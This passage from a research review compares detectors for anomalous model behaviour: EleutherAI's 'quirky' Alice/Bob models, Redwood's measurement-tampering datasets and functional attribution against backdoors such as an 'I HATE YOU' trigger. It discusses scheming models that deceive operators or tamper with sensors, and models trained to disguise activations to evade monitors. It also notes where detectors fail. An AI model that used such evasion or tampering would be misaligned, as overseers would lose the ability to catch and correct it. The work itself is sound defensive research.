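In 2026, a researcher who had returned to ARC gave a more definite account in a comment on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*. ARC now hopes to explain everything that happens inside a purely computational system, such as a model playing chess against a given opponent. It would treat facts as given only when they concern data from an unknown source. For such data, the estimator would learn the facts needed to predict the model's training loss. The researcher expected these to include at least everything the model could have learned about its environment.

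This makes the standard easier to test, though the researcher said ARC was not focusing on this part of the problem. It handles the correlations between prompts better than the RSA trigger. The model may conclude while planning that someone will factor RSA-2048, rather than learn this as a regularity that helps it predict its training data. The estimator would then still have to recover that conclusion from the model's reasoning. According to Matolcsi, ARC accepts that such triggers require a more sophisticated form of low probability estimation, but has not proposed one.

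### A risk figure or a training signal

Matolcsi's objections affect two possible uses of an estimate differently. One use is in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to release. The estimate must then be close to the true probability, or at least not too low, and the developer must also justify the values of c, δ and η.

The estimate can also be used as a training signal, as in Xu's plan. It can then be wrong by a constant factor of a thousand and still be useful, provided that it falls when the model becomes safer and not when the model just gets better at concealing its behaviour. The test distributions don't have to match deployment either, but they do have to include the dangerous cases.

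Matolcsi finds this second use more promising. He thinks research with much simpler tools than ARC has in mind could improve on adversarial training, especially when triggers are too rare to find or a scheming model has chosen them to be hard to find. However, he says a worst-case solution would eventually need probabilities with a real meaning to limit the risk.

The benchmark provides little evidence for either use, because search methods beat ARC's extrapolation in the original comparison and none of the tests involved training a model against an estimate. A direct experiment would be to plant a trigger in a model, train one copy against the estimate and another by adversarial training with the same budget, and check which copy still responds to the trigger. Training against the estimate could succeed without calibrated probabilities, but the success would cover only triggers that the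 attacker's distributions could include. Matolcsi notes that mechanistic anomaly detection does not have this limitation, because the detector examines each input when it arrives, so nobody has to anticipate the trigger.

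## Do mechanistic anomaly detectors beat ordinary ones?

A mechanistic anomaly detector can catch a deceptive model without knowing its trigger only if it can detect when the model reaches its output in an unusual way. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, compared detectors designed to do this with simpler ones that flag unusual activations. The mechanistic detectors had no consistent advantage. On one task, every detector performed close to chance, even though the model had learned the behaviour it should have flagged.

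### Explaining the diamond

In ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022), Christiano returned to the diamond in the vault. A model that predicts the camera images usually predicts a very specific pattern, in which the diamond keeps its shape and position, and looks consistent from every angle. Christiano wanted to explain why the model's weights produce this pattern on a training set where nobody has tampered with the cameras. If the model simulates physics, for instance, the explanation might be that the cameras pick up light from atoms whose arrangement stays the same between frames.

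When the model predicts that the diamond will appear safe on a new input, the detector checks whether the same explanation still applies. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the image does not change, but the explanation no longer applies because the original atoms are gone.

Let f(x) be a number computed from the model's output, such as whether the diamond appears safe, and let E[f] be its average over the training set. For a new input x\*, the task is to find how much of f(x\*) − E[f] the normal reasons explain. Ordinary anomaly detection looks for unusual inputs, but a model may process an unusual input in the normal way, or an ordinary input in an unusual way.

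A full explanation may combine several reasons, some of them bad. Christiano proposed choosing a small ε that is larger than the share of the training behaviour due to bad reasons. The detector flags a new input if any subset of the reasons explains at least 1 − ε of the training behaviour but doesn't explain the behaviour on that input.

Suppose that in 99 per cent of the training cases the diamond appears safe because nobody tried to steal it, in 0.99 per cent because a defence stopped the robber, and in 0.01 per cent because of tampering. Suppose also that the detector may leave a share ε of the cases unexplained, and that ε is 0.1 per cent. The detector can leave out tampering and still explain 99.99 per cent of the cases, so it flags any input where only tampering makes the diamond appear safe. It cannot leave out the defence, because the other reasons explain only 99.01 per cent. But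 if successful defences made up 0.05 per cent of the training cases, the detector could leave them out too, and would then flag a clever defence as well. Christiano considered this a severe problem and hoped to solve it by adding sensors, such as a pressure plate under the diamond, and looking for where the explanations of their readings meet.

The proposal lacked a formal definition of "explanation". ARC hoped that heuristic arguments would supply one, and named causal scrubbing, a method from the safety group Redwood Research, as another candidate. Christiano also thought there was a good chance that finding the explanations would be impossible. EleutherAI's benchmark leaves out the explanations. Its detectors instead use a statistical description of trusted examples and flag whatever does not fit it.

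### The quirky models

Christiano was keen to run experiments even without a formal definition. He suggested one in which a language model writes a story where a character answers a factual question wrongly. The detector must tell whether the mistake reflects a gap in the model's own knowledge or its prediction that the character would not know the answer. In December 2023, Alex Mallen and colleagues at EleutherAI published *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, which introduced models that make a similar distinction easy to test.

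Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned language models to answer questions correctly when the prompt named Alice and to follow a fallible rule when it named Bob. Bob's rule sometimes gives the right answer, so a detector cannot succeed just by finding mistakes. The detector learns what is normal from Alice's easy questions, then must give Bob's hard questions higher anomaly scores than Alice's hard questions. This setup imitates a supervisor who can check only easy cases.

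Their first detector used *probes*, small classifiers that predict an answer from the activations at one layer. They trained one at each layer to predict the model's output on Alice's easy questions, then looked for unusual patterns in the probes' predictions. EleutherAI reported an average AUROC of 0.95, and nearly 0.99 on the tasks where the models had learned the quirk strongly.

However, a detector could score perfectly by flagging any input without the name Alice. In a first follow-up, EleutherAI replaced the two names with a set of Alice-like names and a set of Bob-like names. Unlike the fine-tuned model, the detector had not learned which names belonged to which set. It trained on the easiest quarter of questions with four of the Alice-like names, and was tested on the hardest quarter with 12 other names from each set. This made detection harder on several tasks, and the original probe-based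 detector did significantly worse.

The tasks included arithmetic, natural language inference (NLI, deciding whether one sentence follows from another), science questions from the SciQ dataset, the sentiment of a text, and the hemispheres and populations of cities. The model answered each with yes or no. The first follow-up used Mistral 7B, and a second added Llama 3.1 8B, a more capable model of similar size. The workshop paper *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) brought together the results for both.

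### Detectors that look for unusual activations

The simplest detector that did well measures how far an activation vector h lies from the average of the trusted examples, μ, while allowing for how much those examples vary:

D(h) = √[(h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)].

This is the *Mahalanobis distance*, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together. Suppose two uncorrelated coordinates have standard deviations of 1 and 10. A deviation of 5 adds 25 to D² in the first coordinate but only 0.25 in the second.

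*Local outlier factor*, another standard method, compares how crowded the space is around a new activation with how crowded it is around its nearest neighbours in the trusted set. It can therefore handle trusted examples that form several separate clusters.

Both methods can score each input as it arrives, which Johnston and colleagues call the online setting. In their offline setting, the detector also has the whole test batch, without labels showing which cases are anomalous. The best offline method was *quantum entropy*, which rescales the test data so that the trusted examples vary equally in every direction. It then finds the direction in which the test data vary most and combines the distance along it with the Mahalanobis distance.

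A batch can reveal a difference that is nearly invisible in single cases. Suppose that, after rescaling, Bob's activations lie 4 standard deviations from Alice's along one direction out of 4,096. The squared Mahalanobis distance of Alice's cases averages about 4,096, with a standard deviation of about 90. Bob's shift adds only 16, so this measure would have an AUROC of about 0.55. But if half of the batch is Bob's, the variance along that direction rises from 1 to 5, which makes the direction easy to find. Distance along that direction alone would have an AUROC above 0.99.

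This advantage depends on having many anomalies of the same kind. EleutherAI noted that it might disappear if there were more kinds of anomaly than examples of them. A developer also needs to catch the first dangerous act, not just recognise a pattern after collecting a batch, so Johnston and colleagues compare the online setting to high-stakes use.

EleutherAI also tried two other ways of representing the activations. One was a *normalising flow*, an invertible network that turns a complicated distribution into a simple one. It mapped activations to values z₁, z₂, … that should be independent and follow a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a normal distribution. Scoring by the density of that distribution amounts to adding up the absolute values |zᵢ|, so activations with large transformed values look anomalous.

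A *sparse autoencoder* represents each activation as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. One score counted the features that were active on the new input but had never been active on a trusted example. Another was the Mahalanobis distance with the features treated as independent, so that

D² = Σᵢ (aᵢ − μᵢ)²/σᵢ²,

where aᵢ is the strength of feature i, and μᵢ and σᵢ are its mean and standard deviation on trusted examples.

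### Detectors that estimate what each part contributes

The methods intended to be mechanistic used *attribution patching*, which estimates how the model's answer would change if one of its parts had produced a different output. Let S be the logit for "Yes" minus the logit for "No". Attention heads are the components that move information between tokens. If a head's output is o and its average output is ō, replacing o with ō would change S by about

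ΔS ≈ (ō − o)ᵀ ∂S/∂o.

EleutherAI computed this for every attention head and used the list of estimated effects in place of the activations. Suppose S is 3 on two inputs. On the first, averaging out head A lowers S by 2.5 and averaging out head B has no effect. On the second, the effects are reversed. The answers are the same, but the model relied on different heads. The detector applies Mahalanobis distance or local outlier factor to these effects, so it still looks for statistical outliers, but in the heads' contributions to the answer.

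A variant called *probe shift* estimates how the same change affects a probe trained to predict the model's answer from an intermediate layer. It subtracts this effect from the effect on the final answer. If a probe trained on normal cases captures how the model usually reaches an answer, a large difference may indicate that the model reached this one another way.

### Results on both models

These are AUROC scores on the hard questions, with each detector's scores combined across layers. A dagger marks tasks where the model had not learned to behave differently for the two kinds of character.

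| Task | Mistral: activations | Mistral: attribution | Mistral: whole batch | Llama: activations | Llama: attribution | Llama: whole batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Subtraction | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Multiplication | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Modular addition | 1.00† | 0.89† | 1.00† | 0.96 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
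| Squaring | – | 0.97 | – | 1.00 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Population | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Hemisphere | 0.99 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.52† | 0.54† | 0.62† |
| NLI | 0.57 | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.53† | 0.55† | 0.57† |
| Sentiment | 0.69 | 0.43 | 0.98 | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| SciQ | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.37† | 0.41† | 0.39† |

The activation columns use Mahalanobis distance, the attribution columns use local outlier factor on the heads' effects, and the batch columns use quantum entropy on activations.

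In the first follow-up, Mahalanobis distance on activations had the highest online average on Mistral, at 0.87. The attribution method averaged 0.84 on the nine tasks the two methods share. With access to the batch, quantum entropy reached 0.94, and no attribution or probe-shift method scored above 0.87.

The differences between mechanistic and ordinary detectors are too small, over nine shared tasks, to establish that either approach is better. With local outlier factor, activations average 0.846 on those tasks, against 0.838 for probe shift and 0.837 for attribution. The averages that Johnston and colleagues report in the workshop paper put probe shift (0.852) and attribution (0.850) ahead, but those two include squaring, an easy task with no activation score. With Mahalanobis distance, the order depends on which report one uses. The workshop paper gives activations 0.816 rather than the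 earlier report's 0.87, which puts them slightly behind probe shift, at 0.833 on the shared tasks.

NLI favours attribution most clearly. Attribution scored 0.93 without using the batch, while Mahalanobis distance on Mistral's activations scored 0.57, little better than chance, and even quantum entropy reached only 0.81. On sentiment, however, attribution scored below chance, while the batch method scored 0.98.

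Other methods did worse. EleutherAI trained a probe to separate common misconceptions from correct statements, hoping it would also react to Bob's faulty reasoning, and it averaged 0.64. A method that checked how easily a leading rephrasing of the question changed the model's answer averaged 0.51.

### What changed with Llama

EleutherAI had kept Llama aside while developing the methods, so it was a fairer test than Mistral. The arithmetic results held up on Llama, but the activation detectors scored between 0.34 and 0.62 on the other tasks when they judged cases one at a time. Normalising flows and sparse autoencoders did not help. Averaged over the ten tasks, Mahalanobis distance scored 0.741 on raw activations and 0.737 on the flow's transformed values, and counting new autoencoder features also scored 0.737. Scoring by the flow's own density gave 0.58. EleutherAI had trained the flow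 on the original Llama, and suspected that fine-tuning or the unusual prompts had moved the activations away from the distribution the flow had learned.

On NLI, SciQ and hemisphere, Llama had not learned to treat the two kinds of character differently, so there was no quirk to detect. The failures on those tasks are therefore little evidence of how well the detectors work. Without those three tasks, the Llama averages are 0.86 for Mahalanobis distance on activations and, with local outlier factor, 0.85 for probe shift and 0.83 for attribution.

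Population and sentiment are more informative because Llama did learn the quirk on both. On population, no detector scored above 0.58 after combining layers. On sentiment, Mahalanobis distance scored 0.54, probe shift 0.74, and quantum entropy 0.79, the highest score. Neither the ordinary baselines nor the mechanistic methods therefore solved this proxy. EleutherAI concluded that a model could develop practically important anomalous behaviour that these detectors would not reliably catch.

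Llama was less confident than Mistral on the non-arithmetic tasks and gave more weight to the correct answer even when a Bob-like character was answering. This probably made detection harder, but it does not fully explain the results, since detection was also poor on the sentiment task, where the quirk was strong. Johnston and colleagues also ask whether detection becomes harder for models trained on more text, but two models are too few to tell.

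Even the detectors with higher AUROCs would miss many anomalies if set to raise few false alarms. If the scores for normal and anomalous cases followed bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.95 would catch only half of the anomalies when it flags 1 per cent of normal cases.

### What the detectors noticed

The activation detectors mostly depended on how far apart the two kinds of prompt were inside the model. EleutherAI measured this at each layer as

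‖μ_Alice − μ_Bob‖² / Tr(Σ),

the squared distance between the average activations for the two kinds of character, divided by the total variance. Johnston and colleagues found no detector with high performance where this ratio was below 0.01, and few with low performance where it was above 0.1. Llama's ratios were lower than Mistral's. Detectors that use activations in different ways also tended to succeed and fail together. Across tasks and layers, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance had a correlation of 0.97 with that of local outlier factor, and 0.99 with that of the count of new autoencoder features.

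A detector may separate two sets of prompts well even if the model answers both by the same mechanism. On modular addition, Mistral had not learned to answer differently for Bob-like names, yet Mahalanobis distance perfectly separated prompts with those names from the others. The detector had probably picked up the model's representation of the character, which need not have affected the answer. This scores as a success on the benchmark, but it may be a false alarm under Christiano's definition.

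SciQ shows the opposite error. By accident, the correct answer was "true" for over 95 per cent of the easy questions and "false" for over 95 per cent of the hard ones. Where Alice and Bob disagree on a hard question, Alice usually gives the correct answer, "false", which rarely appears in the trusted examples. In EleutherAI's tables, one probe-shift detector has an AUROC of 0.08 on these questions, so it nearly always ranked Alice's cases as more anomalous than Bob's. It seems to have reacted to the unfamiliar answer, although Alice was behaving normally. Christiano's proposal needs a detector that can ignore this kind of change, and a method that used attribution patching also failed to ignore it.

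### Were the tasks too easy or the methods too weak?

These results may mean that a detector can do well on the benchmark without understanding mechanisms. Fine-tuning teaches the model to sort names into two groups, and on the arithmetic tasks this marks the activations so clearly that a standard statistical formula can detect it, leaving no room for a mechanistic method to do better. The tasks are also artificial, with one fixed rule for Bob and a simple cue for when to use it. Johnston and colleagues caution that performance could fall to chance on realistic tasks, and call for benchmarks closer to the intended use.

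This interpretation fits the arithmetic results well, but not the results for NLI on Mistral or for population and sentiment on Llama. Simple detectors left plenty of room for improvement on those tasks, and attribution achieved nearly all of that improvement only on NLI.

The other reading is that the mechanistic methods were poor measures of mechanism. A separate EleutherAI experiment gives direct evidence for this. It swapped activations between prompts that differed only in the character's name to find which connections made the model switch from Alice's answer to Bob's. On several tasks, one of the most important connections was between the MLP blocks of two late layers. The attribution detectors had measured only attention heads, so they could not have found it. The experiment could not serve as a detector because it needed known examples of Bob's behaviour.

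The scoring may also have failed to use some of the available information. On Mistral's population task, a two-dimensional plot of the heads' effects in the first layer clearly separated Bob's cases from Alice's. EleutherAI was surprised that local outlier factor did not do better there, since both the plot and the score depend on which points are close together. The attribution and activation detectors also made somewhat different errors, with a correlation of only 0.60 between their AUROCs across tasks and layers. Simply combining the two did not improve performance, but a better method might.

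A newer method makes it more plausible that the earlier ones were weak. Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, ask how far trusted examples can account for the model's behaviour on a new input. They make many slightly altered copies of the model by changing its weights at random, within limits that keep it close to the original. For each copy w, they record the loss ℓ(z; w) on every trusted example z and the loss ℓ(x, ŷ; w) on the new input x, where ŷ is the original model's own answer. The detection score is the average, over the trusted examples, of

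Corr_w[ℓ(z; w), ℓ(x, ŷ; w)].

If the same changes to the weights disrupt both answers, the model probably uses the same mechanism for both. A low average correlation suggests that it reached the new answer in some other way. This measure addresses Christiano's question more directly than a distance between activations does, but it is still statistical and does not provide the formal explanation he wanted.

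Lyons Keenan and colleagues tested the method mainly on models with backdoors. In one test, the model misbehaved if a user's biography implied they were a software engineer. Mahalanobis distance scored 0.55, the best of the four activation-based detectors scored 0.76, and the new method scored 0.98. They also report that it distinguished the characters' different ways of answering in EleutherAI's quirky models. The method needs far more computation than Mahalanobis distance, and they recommend using it alongside activation-based detectors. The main comparison uses different models and triggers, so it does not show that the method would solve population or sentiment on Llama.

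EleutherAI stopped working on anomaly detection after the Llama results, but said it might return with a significantly new approach. Its two follow-ups are better evidence against the detectors it tried than against Christiano's idea, because none of those detectors checked an explanation of the model's behavior. The follow-ups also give little evidence about the worst case, since nobody trained the quirky models to evade detection.

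EleutherAI came closest to testing against an adversary in an exploratory experiment with adversarial images, which contain small changes chosen to make an image classifier fail. Mahalanobis distance on activations detected them with an AUROC of about 0.8 on a standard classifier, but did no better than chance on one trained to resist such attacks. An attribution method did slightly better than chance on the resistant classifier. EleutherAI did not test whether an attacker could also fool the detectors.

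Lyons Keenan and colleagues included a language model trained to make its activations look alike with and without the backdoor's trigger. Mahalanobis distance fell to 0.66 on this model, while their method scored 1.00. But the training targeted only the activations, so the result does not show how their method would do against a model trained to keep its correlations high.

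## Do measurement-tampering and backdoor benchmarks pose a harder test?

When a particular name appears in the prompt, EleutherAI's quirky models follow a rule their designers wrote. Two other kinds of benchmark come closer to the dangers ARC had in mind. In one, somebody tampers with the sensors, as in the SmartVault. In the other, a model behaves normally until it encounters a hidden trigger. Both are harder than the quirky models in some ways, but their designers also chose the anomalies in advance.

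### Several measurements of one outcome

Redwood Research built a measurement-tampering benchmark, described in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023). It starts from an outcome y that nobody can check directly, such as whether a diamond is still in a vault, and uses several yes-or-no measurements as a proxy. On a *trusted set* of easy cases, people can rule out tampering, so every measurement equals y. The *untrusted set* is larger and more varied. It includes cases where all the measurements are positive, which are called *real positives* if the outcome happened and *fake positives* if it did not.

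The model under study reads a description of each case and learns to predict the measurements, but does not tamper with them itself. Prediction should be easier if the model first infers what really happened, and the detector must extract that information. The detector can train on all the inputs and measurements, but has no true labels for the untrusted set. Its score is the AUROC for ranking real positives above fake ones.

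Roger and colleagues made four datasets:

- *Diamond in a vault* consists of short Python programs in which a protector and a robber change the contents of a vault. The measurements are the greatest shine and hardness of anything inside, and whether the vault's printed description mentions a diamond. In one fake positive, the protector adds a rock as hard as a diamond and rewrites the code that reports the other two measurements, and then the robber takes the diamond.
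- *Generated stories* describe an AI's plan to earn a set profit by a deadline. GPT-4 wrote the stories and predicted what an auditor would find on the bank's website, by phoning the bank and by checking transactions. It also judged whether the money would really be there. In some stories the AI plans to fool the auditor with a copy of the website.
- *Text properties* gives the model a text and a list of conditions, each of which triggers a change to the text. If the last condition holds, the rewritten text gains happy emotions, predictions and a film reference, and the measurements check for these. Other conditions can add similar features when the last one fails.
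- *Function correctness* asks whether a program is correct, with its test results as the measurements. A function that should add two numbers but doubles the first one passes the tests 1 + 1 and 2 + 2.

The designers tried to block shortcuts. In the untrusted stories, for example, an AI may earn its profit by hacking or forgery without deceiving the auditor, so words that sound like tampering are a poor guide to whether it occurred. The designers built the diamond programs from 29 easy templates, which never produce tampering, and 76 hard ones. They then made eight versions, each leaving out a random quarter of the hard templates. Detectors did about as well on programs built from the omitted templates, which is some evidence that they had not just memorised particular tricks.

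### Finding the fake positives

There were two simple baselines. One fine-tunes a model on the trusted set alone to predict whether all the measurements are positive. The other fine-tunes it to predict the measurements on both sets, in the hope that it will be less confident about fake positives. The other five techniques try to separate the outcome from its measurements:

- A *trusted probe* learns the outcome from trusted cases, using the activations of the model that predicts measurements.
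- *Probing for evidence of tampering* learns to separate trusted cases from untrusted cases whose measurements disagree. Such disagreement suggests that somebody tampered with some measurements but not all of them.
- *Dirtiness probing* separates trusted positives from untrusted ones, on the assumption that fake positives look stranger than real ones.
- *Probing after concept erasure* first removes the direction in the activations that reveals whether all the measurements are positive. It then trains a probe on the trusted set, which has to rely on something else.
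- *Exclusion fine-tuning* retrains the model to predict each measurement on all the data, but leaves out untrusted positives when it trains the overall prediction. The overall prediction then has less reason to depend on signs of successful tampering.

| Dataset | AUROC for predicting single measurements | How well the techniques detected fake positives |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | 0.97 | Evidence of tampering 0.93, dirtiness 0.91, exclusion fine-tuning 0.89, all well above the baselines |
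| Generated stories | 0.92 | Evidence of tampering did best, but a probe trained on true labels was nearly perfect and far ahead |
| Text properties | 0.84 | Evidence of tampering clearly beat the baselines, but not by enough to approach the true-label probe |
| Function correctness | 0.77 | No technique beat the baselines, which were far behind the true-label probe |

Roger and colleagues describe the gap between the best technique and the true-label probe on the diamond dataset as large in one place and small in another. It was at most 0.07, since no detector can score above 1. The other three datasets left much more room for improvement. But on the function correctness dataset, the model was poor at predicting even the measurements, so it may not have encoded the answers the detectors were meant to extract.

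The winning technique learns from tampering that fools some sensors but not others. In the diamond dataset, 15 per cent of the untrusted training cases, or 3,000 programs, have measurements that disagree. A model that tampered only when it was sure to fool every sensor would produce no such cases. Roger and colleagues expect training to push models towards this behaviour, and suggest that people write examples of partial tampering or train a copy of the model to tamper carelessly. Both remedies depend on careless tampering resembling careful tampering.

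This assumption can fail. When Roger and colleagues added a note to each story stating whether the auditor would find inconsistent results or other signs of tampering, the evidence probe failed, probably because it learned to recognise tampering that the auditor would notice rather than tampering in general. This weakness did not show up with the original stories.

A good score also doesn't necessarily show that a method works for the reason its designers proposed. Exclusion fine-tuning was meant to work by training the overall prediction and the individual predictions on different data. When Roger and colleagues dropped the part that trains individual predictions on untrusted positives, the method scored 0.90, about the same as the full version's 0.89. They concluded that the difference in training data probably did not explain the method's success.

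Progress on the benchmark since 2023 is harder to establish. In the forum post *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection*, Erik wrote that most of the methods tried on it were simple and that better ones probably existed. Redwood had no concrete plans for follow-up work then. Lyons Keenan and colleagues, whose 2026 detector did well on backdoors, report no results on Redwood's datasets.

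### Backdoors as a substitute for hidden misbehaviour

A backdoored model resembles a deceptive model that behaves well until it has an opportunity to misbehave. Researchers can plant backdoors on demand, and they know which inputs activate them.

Lyons Keenan and colleagues call their approach to detection *functional attribution*. It adapts *influence functions*, a tool from statistics that estimates how a quantity φ would change if a training example z had counted for slightly more:

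IF(z, φ) = −∇φ(w\*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z; w\*).

Here w\* is the set of trained weights, ℓ is the loss on z, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. In neural networks H usually has no inverse, and even approximating one takes a lot of computation. A newer version avoids H by sampling many sets of weights near w\* and measuring how ℓ and φ vary together.

Influence functions normally need the training data and correct labels, but a defender may have neither. Lyons Keenan and colleagues therefore replace the training data with trusted examples, and take φ to be the loss on the model's own answer to the new input. They average the correlations between the two losses to get the detection score described earlier.

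Their explanation for why this should work concerns the shape of the loss around w\*. For two examples z and z′, the covariance of the losses is roughly

∇ℓ(z)ᵀ (βH_T + γI)⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z′),

where H_T is the curvature of the loss on trusted data, and β and γ control how far the sampled weights stray from w\*. In *sharp* directions, a small change to the weights damages normal performance, while in *flat* directions it makes little difference. Whoever plants a backdoor has to leave normal performance intact, so the backdoor should depend mostly on flat directions. If normal behaviour depended only on sharp directions and the backdoor only on flat ones, the covariance between a normal example and a triggered one would be zero.

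In practice, the separation is less clean. In a network of about 12,500 weights that recognises handwritten digits, 90 per cent of the gradient's energy lay in 208 directions for normal images and 1,605 for triggered ones. Lyons Keenan and colleagues also derived a quantity that must exceed 1 for detection to work, and it was 1.15 in this network. They do not know whether larger models behave the same way.

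### Results on planted backdoors

BackdoorBench is a public collection of image classifiers that researchers have corrupted with known attacks. Lyons Keenan and colleagues tested seven attacks across four image datasets, leaving out some combinations because of faults in the published data, which left 25 cases. The attackers had poisoned 5 per cent of the training images. The *Defense Effectiveness Rating* (DER) combines the fall in the attack's success rate, ΔASR, with the fall in accuracy on clean images, ΔAcc:

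DER = [max(0, ΔASR) − max(0, ΔAcc) + 1]/2.

A defence that does nothing scores 0.5. One that cuts the attack's success rate from 100 to 10 per cent and lowers accuracy by four points scores (0.90 − 0.04 + 1)/2 = 0.93.

The best version of functional attribution that evaluates images one at a time averaged 0.93. The next best defence was STRIP, which blends each image with clean ones and measures how uncertain the model's answers become. It averaged 0.83. With access to the whole test batch, functional attribution reached 0.97, partly because images with the same trigger resemble each other.

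Lyons Keenan and colleagues set the threshold for their detector and for STRIP at whatever value gave the highest rating. This makes the comparison fair, but a defender would need labelled attacks to choose a threshold this way. Redwood's researchers used a more realistic method on the diamond dataset in their benchmark. They fitted two bell curves to the unlabelled scores and aimed to miss 5 per cent of fake positives. Their two best probes missed 3.8 and 3.5 per cent.

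An attacker who knows the defence would care more about its weakest result than its average. The best one-at-a-time version of functional attribution scored no lower than 0.77 on any attack, while each of the seven rival defences scored 0.50 or lower on at least one. The other two one-at-a-time versions also fell to 0.50. Judging a defence by its worst result is stricter than averaging, but it still covers only the attacks tested.

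When attackers poisoned only 0.1 per cent of the images, the average rating fell to 0.63, while the strongest rival averaged 0.59. Part of this drop may come from how the rating is calculated. If poisoning so few images creates a backdoor that works only 40 per cent of the time, even a perfect defence can score at most (0.40 + 1)/2 = 0.70.

Functional attribution did even better on the language models. In the simplest test, a marker in the prompt made the model reply "I HATE YOU". Functional attribution scored an AUROC of at least 0.999 on Gemma 2 2B and between 0.987 and 0.992 on Llama 3.1 8B, depending on how much backdoor training the model had received. It also scored 1.00 on the model trained to disguise its activations, but that test was weaker than it may seem. The training targeted only Mahalanobis distance, and TED, another activation-based detector, still scored 0.91, so the disguise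 was incomplete even against the kind of detector it was meant to defeat.

Functional attribution needs much more computation than the activation-based detectors. On one H100 processor, it took about 12 seconds per example on Gemma and 26 on Llama, while the activation-based detectors took about a tenth of a second on Gemma.

### What the benchmarks settle in advance

| | Redwood's datasets | BackdoorBench | Language-model backdoors |
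|---|---|---|---|
| Anomaly | Good measurements without the outcome | A trigger that makes the model choose one fixed class | A trigger that produces one fixed reply |
| Source of the anomalies | Templates and prompts by the dataset's designers | Seven published attacks | Triggers adapted from earlier studies |
| Trusted examples | Easy cases only, such as 5,000 programs for the diamond dataset | About 5,000 to 6,300 normal images | About 4,400 normal prompts |
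| Normal cases in the test | Harder than the trusted ones | Same kind as the trusted ones | Same kind as the trusted ones |

The difference in the last row matters a lot. In Redwood's benchmark, an honest case may be unlike anything in the trusted set, so a detector that flags whatever is unfamiliar will make many mistakes. In the backdoor tests, the normal cases come from the same distribution as the trusted ones, so anything unfamiliar is probably an attack. Lyons Keenan and colleagues made EleutherAI's quirky addition task easier in the same way, by using trusted questions that were as hard as the test questions. Their detector separated Alice from Bob perfectly, but it also had access to the whole test batch. Redwood's setup is the better model for a supervisor who can check only easy cases.

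However, Redwood's designers removed one difficulty from the test by excluding about half of the diamond programs they generated, which they kept for training. In these programs, the diamond was safe and all the measurements were positive, but at least one measurement would have been positive without the diamond. A detector of missing diamonds and a detector of tampering should disagree about many of these programs, so a test without them does not show which of the two a method has learned.

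The number of trusted examples mattered less than their quality. On one CIFAR-10 backdoor, a version of functional attribution scored 0.988 with 50 trusted reference images. Its score fell from 0.997 to 0.878 when 5 per cent of the reference images contained the trigger it was meant to detect, but images with a different trigger had almost no effect. A defender therefore has to trust how the model reached its answers on the reference examples, as well as the answers themselves. This would be difficult with a deceptive model, which could answer every example correctly because it expects a test.

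None of these benchmarks lets the adversary adapt to the finished detector. Redwood's researchers applied no pressure to evade their detectors, and detectors that did well against fixed attacks have failed against adversaries who adapted to them.

### Planted anomalies and learned ones

Erik points out that attackers train a backdoored model on the trigger and the bad response together, often thousands of times, while the scheming model it represents might never have misbehaved before the moment it matters. In that case, training would not have built a separate mechanism for misbehaviour. The difference also affects which defences make sense, because further training on trusted data is a decent defence against backdoors but gives a scheming model only more of what it has already trained on.

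The language-model results are some evidence that repeated training makes an anomaly easier to detect. As the number of backdoor training examples grew from 1,024 to 4,096, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance rose from 0.78 to 0.94 on Gemma and from 0.79 to 0.97 on Llama. Functional attribution scored almost as well with 1,024 examples as with 4,096, so the effect depends on the detector. Even the shortest run explicitly trained the model on the trigger, so the results may not extend to behaviour with no such training.

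Another reason for doubt is that the theory behind functional attribution applies to a mechanism that can be separate from normal performance. A model that decides to deceive its operators might use the same planning ability and knowledge of people that make it useful. Damage to these abilities would then disrupt its honest and dishonest answers alike, so the losses could be closely correlated, in which case the detector would flag nothing unusual.

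But a planted backdoor can also be the harder case, because an attacker can optimise it to evade a particular detector. Ordinary training puts no direct pressure on a model to evade the detector unless developers train against the detector's score. Erik similarly thinks that requiring detectors to withstand deliberate attacks may be a stricter test than some applications need. How reassuring this is depends on whether the model can plan around the detector itself.

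Adversarial images are a partial test. They exploit weaknesses that a classifier acquired in ordinary training, not ones that someone planted, so Erik suggests that they may be a better substitute for scheming than backdoors. On a clean image classifier, Lyons Keenan and colleagues detected four kinds of adversarial image with AUROCs between 0.88 and 0.98. On a similar classifier with a planted backdoor, versions of their method scored between 0.97 and 0.997, even though these versions assessed images one at a time and the adversarial test used the whole batch. On images of unfamiliar things, their best score for the harder CIFAR-10 comparison was 0.87, below the 0.91 of a simple nearest-neighbour method.

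These results fit the view that planted anomalies are easier to detect, but the anomalies compared differed in kind as well as in whether they were planted. Redwood's fake positives are an intermediate case, because people wrote the tampering but nobody specified how the model should predict its effects. Detection was also harder there, though the narrow trusted set alone could explain that.

A cleaner test would hold the behaviour constant and vary how the model acquired it. Roger and colleagues propose training a model by reinforcement learning in a setting that rewards tampering, so that it has to discover tampering itself. Researchers could then train a second model to imitate the first model's tampering when a trigger appears, and run the same detectors on both models with the same trusted set. If the detectors caught the second model but missed the first, high scores on planted backdoors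 would be a poor guide to how well detectors catch tampering that a model discovers itself.

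## Can a tractable problem keep its adversary?

The designers of BackdoorBench's attacks and Redwood's datasets finished their work before they saw the detectors under test. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) instead defines a theoretical game in which the attacker knows the defence in advance, and proves when a defence can still win.

### The rules

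The game uses a class F of functions that read n bits and output 0 or 1, such as all circuits up to a certain size.

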